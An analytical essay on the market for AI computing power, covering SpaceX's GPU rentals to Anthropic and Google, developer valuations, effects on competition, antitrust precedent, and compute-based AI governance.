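Valuations favour owning a leading model over owning computing power. In September 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, according to Sacra. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion, and on December 4 its shares were 45% above the offer price, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That makes the company worth about $2.2 trillion, or 27 times Sacra's estimate of its annualized revenue, $80 billion. Nvidia, which was already extremely profitable, was worth about 22 times its annualized revenue when it first reached $5 trillion in October 2025.

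OpenAI shows that having a leading model doesn't guarantee investors' support. It was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, nearly three times Anthropic's valuation a month earlier. It is now struggling to raise $20 billion, even after lowering its target valuation.

Lenders are wary of CoreWeave too. Dina reports that a new loan backed by customer contracts might cost it 7% to 7.5% a year, about half the rate on its riskier bonds. Those bonds therefore pay around 14% or 15%, compared with an average of 5.855% on SpaceX's. Both companies rent out the same kind of chip, so most of the difference probably comes from Starlink and the rest of SpaceX's business. Valuations are forecasts and these could change quickly, but for now investors would much rather own the leading AI company that rents computing power than a typical company that supplies it.

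### The case for computing power

One argument for owning computing power is that a lead in models rarely lasts. In 2026, Grok went from far behind to nearly level in about three and a half months, then fell back just as quickly. Customers can switch as soon as a better model appears. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them with each new release. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

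OpenAI is an even better example. GPT-6.2 came second on Artificial Analysis' index, but developers didn't like using it. According to Huxiu, it attracted 5.9% of API spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. OpenAI's annualized revenue has been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, around 20% below its internal target. One disappointing release did much of that damage, only two months after a very successful one.

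Competition is also pushing prices down. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, 20% less than for Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on a freely downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, and Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December.

A company that rents out computing power doesn't have to guess which model will win. If customers leave Claude for Gemini, Google will need more chips and Anthropic fewer, and the same GPUs can serve either. Morningstar argued in May that if Grok were SpaceX's real advantage, Anthropic would be the last company to rent the servers that train it. It concluded that the data centres were valuable whatever model ran on them. Sean Cray of Moody's told Quiroz-Gutierrez that other companies would probably want the capacity too.

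Because SpaceX owns its GPUs, it can also take them back from renters on 90 days' notice and use them for its own models if Grok 5 does well. A company that owns only a model has no GPUs to rent out if that model fails.

This argument is strong on the risk of relying on one model but weaker on chips, because GPUs lose value every year. The rent on an H100 fell by about half between 2023 and 2025. The power supply, the sites and above all the ability to build faster than anyone else might last. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who call SpaceX the most profitable neocloud on earth, base their optimism mainly on that speed. If they are right, SpaceX's most durable asset is its construction business rather than the computers it has already installed.

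### The case for the leading model

The opposing argument starts from Ricardo's point about grain. A GPU produces nothing people want until it runs a model, so all of SpaceX's rental income comes from what its tenants earn from their models or raise from investors. If those sources shrink, rents have to fall, however well SpaceX runs its data centres.

Forlini reports that on December 4, the day the report about OpenAI's flat revenue came out, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's 8%, while Anthropic's hardly moved. Nvidia's chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before, which probably explains part of the fall. But OpenAI is one of CoreWeave's main customers, and it makes sense that bad news about OpenAI would hurt a company that rents it computing power more than a competitor.

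SemiAnalysis' forecast of $300 billion a year in rent for SpaceX also depends on model revenue growing very quickly. If tenants earned $1.72 for each dollar of rent, as Anthropic did on its compute spending in the third quarter, they would need about $516 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI together have about $130 billion. Google and other companies could pay some of the rent, and investors could cover losses for a while, but the AI companies would still have to grow several times over while paying their other suppliers.

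Many more chips are on the way. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose 40% in a single quarter, from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Companies don't usually increase such orders that much unless they expect to sell a lot more. When those chips are running, Anthropic will be able to rent computing power from more companies. Its customers may also have more good models to choose from, but so far Anthropic has kept growing despite strong competition.

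On this view, a leading developer is also in a better position during the shortage than it appears from its accounts. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was partly due to SpaceX's high prices. If the same compute became cheaper and Anthropic's own prices held up, the savings would add directly to its profit. Its operations already generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year.

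The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic's prices would hold up. Cheaper chips would help every developer, and some would use the savings to undercut Claude. A developer also has to keep spending heavily to stay in front. OpenAI had a very good third quarter but was in difficulty by November.

For 2026, the evidence better supports the second argument. CoreWeave's thin margin suggests that owning GPUs isn't enough on its own, and SpaceX's high fees depend on a shortage that its tenants' sales created. Still, the first argument explains why SpaceX had little to lose by renting to a company with a leading model, since it had no leading model of its own to give up.

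### What would settle the argument?

Both Anthropic and Google can leave their SpaceX contracts in the first half of 2027, and a lot of new capacity is due by the end of that year. Changes in rents and model prices over that period should show which side is closer to right.

| What to watch | Would favour computing power | Would favour the leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Rents for the same type of chip | Stay high as new capacity opens | Fall towards cost |
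| Anthropic's contract with SpaceX | Continues at the same or a higher price | Ends, or continues at a lower price |
| Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute | Stays below $2.08 | Rises well above $2.08 |
| Customers' choice of model | Moves with every release, mostly on price | Stays with the leader despite cheaper rivals |
| CoreWeave's operating income | Grows to exceed its interest | Stays below its interest |

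None of these is decisive alone. Anthropic might stop renting from SpaceX because it has found cheaper chips, which would be bad for owners of computing power, or because customers have left Claude, which would be bad for model owners too. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute could also fall because it had started training a much larger model.

Rents and model prices could also fall together. The benefit would then go mostly to the businesses and people who use AI, and data centres and leading models would both be worth less than investors now think. Similarly, overbuilding of railways and fibre-optic cables ruined many of their owners and left everyone else with cheap transport and internet access.

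## What do the rentals do to competition among frontier developers?

So far the rentals have probably helped competition. They gave Anthropic enough computing power to keep growing, and Grok, the model they might have weakened, had few customers to lose. They could hurt competition later, because Anthropic now depends on a competitor and SpaceX has almost no rivals in renting out large blocks of chips at short notice. Meta considered entering that business, but by early December it was close to renting far more computing power from others than it had discussed renting out.

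### Who owns, builds and rents what?

| Developer | Own data centres | Own chip designs | Frontier model | Rents from | Rents to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Few, mostly partners' sites | None known | Yes (Claude) | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX | None known |
| OpenAI | Few, mostly partners' sites | Yes, with Broadcom | Yes (GPT) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | None known |
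| Google | Yes | Yes (TPUs) | Yes (Gemini) | SpaceX | Anthropic, Meta and others |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its own account (Muse Wonder) | CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Google | Considering it |
| SpaceX | Yes | Chip factory planned | Behind (Grok) | None known | Anthropic, Google, smaller customers |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | Behind (Qwen) | None known | Cloud customers |
| DeepSeek | Some chips of its own | None known | Behind (DeepSeek) | Not disclosed | None known |
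| Moonshot AI | None known | None known | Behind (Kimi) | Cloud companies | None known |

Anthropic has begun to get sites designed for its own use. Built In's *AI’s Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush* describes its $50 billion partnership with the neocloud Fluidstack to build data centres for Claude in Texas and New York. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the site of TeraFab, SpaceX's chip factory project in Texas, to include a data centre for outside tenants as well. Meta (2026) calls Muse Wonder, which it launched in October, its "first frontier model".

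Google is the only American company in the table with its own data centres, widely used chips, a leading model and a large cloud business. It still rents from SpaceX, which shows how severe the shortage is.

A few companies also account for much of the spending. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites a forecast that technology companies will invest about $790 billion in infrastructure in 2026. Meta plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion and Google more than $180 billion, which together is about 40% of that. SpaceX will spend roughly $70 billion on AI this year. These totals include some non-AI equipment, so they only roughly indicate who will own the chips.

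Companies have owned a growing share of AI computing power for years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, covers 500 large AI computing clusters. Companies owned about 40% of the clusters' combined performance in 2019 and 80% in 2025, as universities and governments fell behind. The United States had about three quarters of the total and China 15%. The data covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

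### Google's overlapping positions

Google has several relationships with each of these rivals:

- **Anthropic** competes with Google in models and rents its chips. Google is also a shareholder. The *New York Times* reported in March 2025, from court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes or board seats.
- **SpaceX** competes with Google in models and is its landlord. Google may also own part of it. SpaceX announced in January 2015 that Google and the investment firm Fidelity had together paid $1 billion for just under 10% of the company.
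- **Meta** competes with Google in advertising and models, and is negotiating to rent many more of its chips.

It isn't clear how much of its 2015 stake in SpaceX Google has kept. If it still owned 5% when SpaceX listed in June, the shares were worth about $88 billion, or eight years of the fees Google pays for SpaceX's chips. As a shareholder, Google would then benefit slightly from the rent that it and Anthropic pay SpaceX.

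Owning part of a competitor gives a company some reason to compete less hard, an effect that Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop analysed in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000). If Google owns 14% of Anthropic and wins a customer who would have earned Anthropic $100 of profit, Google earns the same $100 but loses $14 from its share of Anthropic's profit, a net gain of $86. Google still has plenty of reason to compete, and nothing suggests that it has held Gemini back.

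Google's role as a supplier probably matters more. It rents chips from SpaceX for about $11 billion a year while committing its own chips to Anthropic for an average of at least $17 billion a year. Google could keep more of its chips for Gemini, but it also wants its TPUs to compete with Nvidia's GPUs. That requires large outside customers, and Anthropic is one of the largest available. By pursuing chip sales, Google therefore helps keep a rival model, Claude, at the frontier.

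So many overlapping relationships could also make companies reluctant to compete aggressively. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990) that companies that compete in several markets can sometimes keep prices high more easily, because each can retaliate in more of them. The effect depends on differences between the companies or markets and is absent in the simplest cases. There is little sign of it among AI developers yet, since model prices fell in 2026.

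Similar ties exist in China. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi.

### Is Meta making the same choice as SpaceX?

Meta looked like the company most likely to copy SpaceX, because it had a huge building programme and, until October, no model it considered to be at the frontier. Quartz (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in October 2025 that companies had offered to buy computing capacity for more than Meta had paid for it. In May 2026 he said Meta was considering a cloud business, partly to show investors that its AI spending could bring in new revenue. In July he confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

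Anthropic had proposed leasing computing power from Meta in June. It would have paid up to $10 billion over two years in monthly instalments, and either side could have left early, according to Verdict, which cites a Reuters report based on one unnamed source. The talks were at an early stage. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026) noted that a deal could have Meta competing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud computing.

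Meta does not appear to have signed a contract by early December, and it has not said whether the talks ended. The lease would have been small for Meta. For $5 billion a year, it would have gotten about 0.1 gigawatts at the price Google pays SpaceX, or 0.4 gigawatts at an ordinary market price. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) reports that Meta contracted for more than 5 gigawatts from other companies in the first half of 2026 alone.

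Meta has since moved further towards renting from others. 财联社's *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026) reported on December 3 that Meta was close to two deals worth tens of billions of dollars each. One is for about 375 megawatts from Crux AI, a joint venture backed by Google's parent company and the investment firm Blackstone. That would be about three quarters of the 500 megawatts Crux AI plans to rent out next year. The other is a five-year lease of TPUs from Google's cloud business. The terms could still change.

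These would add to Meta's long list of computing deals. Built In mentions a $14.2 billion agreement with CoreWeave and a $3 billion one with Nebius. *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026) reports about 1.6 gigawatts of capacity at sites in Texas and Missouri.

#### Why rent capacity and sell it too?

A JP Morgan analyst asked Zuckerberg this on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). He replied that computing power fell far short of demand, and that Meta would balance immediate income against longer-term uses. He thought "it would be foolish to basically just sell all of the compute" when the company could build more valuable AI products on it. He also expected higher margins from selling intelligence than from selling compute.

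财联社 reports that Zuckerberg said renting out capacity was more profitable. He may have said that elsewhere, but on the July call he argued nearly the opposite. He agreed with Musk that other companies would pay a large premium for chips, but disagreed about what to do with the chips.

A company can also profit by renting computing power for several years and subletting it on shorter terms. Microsoft's capacity for OpenAI costs about $14 billion a year per gigawatt, while Google pays SpaceX about $50 billion a year per gigawatt and can leave within months. The margin between two such prices can be large, but if prices fall and the tenants leave, the company still owes its suppliers.

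Meta can wait because its main business is advertising. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe how the company can use spare chips to improve the systems that choose advertisements and posts, which already bring in money. SpaceX had no comparable use for its idle chips. Ontiveros and colleagues also expected Meta to rent out much more if its frontier models failed. Muse Wonder's launch has made that less likely for now, although Meta is under some financial pressure. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter.

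None of the other developers in the table appears to be following SpaceX. Google and Alibaba were cloud companies before they built chatbots, and Anthropic and OpenAI need all the capacity they can get. SpaceX is still the only developer known to have rented much of the computing power it built for its own model to a direct rival.

### How rentals help developers compete

Developers must spend enormous sums on a frontier model before they can sell it. Training costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion, so the developer with the most customers can have the lowest training cost per customer. A developer can also adapt one model to many kinds of work. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra found fierce competition among the leading developers, but thought these economies of scale and scope could concentrate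 the market later. They were also concerned about companies that control several stages of production, such as chips, data centres and models.

Renting lowers one of the barriers to entry, the upfront cost of computing power. Buying 100,000 GPUs and building a data centre for them would cost $4.5 billion to $6.9 billion, based on estimates of SpaceX's construction costs. Renting the same number for six months costs $1.3 billion at $3 per GPU per hour. A start-up with a promising method could train a large model without buying a data centre.

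At the $11.50 an hour that Google pays, six months of renting would cost $5.0 billion, about as much as building. Fast, flexible capacity at that price is useful to a company that already has customers waiting, but it does little for a newcomer. The rentals have therefore mainly helped competition among companies that were already large. Reflection AI, the American start-up reported to be renting from SpaceX, is a partial exception, but the terms of its deal are not public.

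Those large companies do benefit from the rentals. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives an idea of how much computing power Anthropic was buying, but without Colossus, Anthropic would probably still have lost some customers to OpenAI or Google. Much of the first Colossus site had been idle, so renting it out probably also increased the total amount of computing done instead of just moving it between developers.

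SpaceX has also given developers another supplier. This makes Anthropic less dependent on each of its other three main suppliers, all of which build competing models. More suppliers may be coming. Capacity reports that the Japanese investment company SoftBank confirmed its own neocloud, SB Neo, within a day of the news about Meta's plans.

More suppliers would hurt existing neoclouds, whose shares fell sharply on reports that Meta might compete with them. RedMonk (2026) thought the neoclouds had some time, because Meta couldn't build such a business quickly. It was also unclear whether Meta would sell to a few huge customers or to many small ones, and either choice could leave the other market open. For model developers, the extra competition would mostly mean lower rents.

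### How they could hurt competition

#### One developer fewer

The rentals could reduce the number of frontier developers if they lead SpaceX to stop improving Grok. SpaceX hasn't stopped so far, but high rents make stopping more attractive.

Revenue understates what customers would lose if Grok disappeared. Grok, X subscriptions and data licensing together earned about 2% as much as Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter, but a weak developer can become a strong one quickly, as Grok did between April and August. Its low prices also gave its rivals' customers an alternative. Losing Grok would leave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and perhaps Meta at the American frontier, with the Chinese developers behind them. That is a small group, though not unusually small for an industry with such high costs.

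#### A single seller

SpaceX may already have considerable market power in one part of the rental business, large deals that customers can easily leave. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that it earns three to four times as much per megawatt as its peers. They had never seen a deal that was both so large and so easy to leave, and they say few companies can offer one. Neoclouds can't borrow enough to build until they have customers on multi-year contracts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have the money, but prefer deals that bring long-term advantages, such as customers for their own chips. In their view, that left only Oracle and Meta as potential competitors. Meta has apparently decided to keep its chips, which leaves only Oracle.

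High prices will probably attract other suppliers once they can get chips and power. Nvidia has some influence over who gets both. In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped an expansion of a data centre in Abilene, Texas, and Nvidia helped Meta begin talks to lease the site, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). SpaceX expects a large share of Nvidia's production in 2027. If it gets those chips, smaller developers may be unable to buy their own and have to rent from SpaceX.

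#### Refusing to supply a rival

Economists call it foreclosure when a company tries to win its competitors' customers by withholding something those competitors need. This is profitable only if the new customers are worth more than the lost sales.

Anthropic's full fee is $37.2 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. At that rate, the rented capacity would support about $64 billion in annual sales. The table shows how much of these sales SpaceX's own AI products would have to win to replace the rent if SpaceX took the chips back and Anthropic lost them all.

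| What happens to the chips | Rent lost per year | Share of Anthropic's lost sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| They stand idle | $37.2 billion | 58% |
| Another tenant pays half as much | $18.6 billion | 29% |
| Another tenant pays 10% less | $3.7 billion | 6% |
| Another tenant pays the same | None | Any gain is enough |

SpaceX would win little business for Grok by refusing to supply Anthropic. If Anthropic's former customers split between OpenAI and SpaceX in proportion to those companies' current sales, Grok would get 4% to 6% of the business, and less once Google took its share. Refusing would therefore make sense only if another tenant offered nearly the same rent.

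The true thresholds are higher than those in the table, because Anthropic would find some replacement chips and so lose fewer sales, and SpaceX would need computing power to serve its new customers. A much better Grok 5 could lower the thresholds. Cursor could too, because it sells access to several companies' models and SpaceX could use it to promote Grok.

Musk may not treat every potential customer the same way. In its outlook, SpaceX assumes no sales to OpenAI, which he has sued. That doesn't mean SpaceX has refused to sell to OpenAI, which may not have asked. But if SpaceX's capacity becomes as important as the company hopes, a personal dispute could affect which developers get enough chips.

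### What have competition authorities said?

The most relevant American study is a January 2025 staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff were concerned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for an AI company to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

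SpaceX's contracts resemble those partnerships only in part:

| Feature | Partnerships the FTC studied | SpaceX's contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the developer | Yes | None known |
| Control or exclusivity rights | Some, varying by deal | None known |
| Spending commitments | Developers must spend much of the investment with the partner | Fixed monthly fees, with exit on 90 days' notice after an initial period |
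| Access to sensitive information | Technical and business information | Probably some, though Anthropic keeps its rights to its models and data |

SpaceX's contracts look better than the partnerships on switching costs, because Anthropic can leave SpaceX far more easily than it can leave Google or Amazon. Access to computing power is a bigger concern, because SpaceX can end the arrangement just as easily.

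In July 2024 the FTC, the Justice Department, the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued a joint statement on generative AI. They warned that a few companies might control scarce inputs such as chips and computing power, and that partnerships between large companies could weaken competition.

The CMA reviewed several partnerships individually and found no grounds for a full merger investigation of Amazon's or Google's partnership with Anthropic, or of Microsoft's with OpenAI. In July 2025 it concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in British cloud services, and recommended considering whether to apply special rules to them. That November the European Commission began investigating whether the two companies' cloud services should face stricter rules under the Digital Markets Act.

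All of this came before SpaceX signed its first large tenant. Since then, no competition authority appears to have announced an investigation of the SpaceX contracts. The SEC's question about the Anthropic agreement concerned only what investors needed to know.

Merger law is a poor fit for these contracts because SpaceX hasn't bought any part of Anthropic, and a service agreement that either side can end in three months gives it no formal control. An authority would more likely have to show that SpaceX had abused a dominant position or made an agreement that harmed competition.

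That would be difficult in the United States, where companies are generally free to choose their customers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court was reluctant to make even a monopolist help its rivals. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains had stopped selling a joint ticket with the fourth, and the Court upheld a verdict against it, partly because it had given up a profitable arrangement in a way that suggested it wanted to hurt its competitor.

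If SpaceX cancelled a lucrative contract and left the chips idle, Anthropic could make a similar argument. Its case would be much weaker if SpaceX used the chips for Grok or rented them to someone else, since either would be an ordinary business reason to cancel. Anthropic would also have to show that SpaceX had monopoly power, which is hard while Anthropic rents from three larger cloud companies.

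### Effects on the pace and safety of AI

The rentals have probably sped up AI development somewhat, because they put idle chips to use. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

The rentals also affect who could enforce safety rules. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that companies renting out computing power should help regulators by checking who their customers are, keeping records of very large training runs and cutting off customers who break the law. A provider that also builds models would have a conflict of interest, because it could use a safety rule as a pretext for cutting off a rival. Regulators could reduce that risk by deciding themselves which customers to cut off.

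Concentration also matters for safety. In an earlier paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several. Because a monopoly's customers can't easily leave if a model is unsafe or unreliable, Vipra and Korinek thought regulators should set minimum standards for the most capable models while keeping the market open to new competitors.
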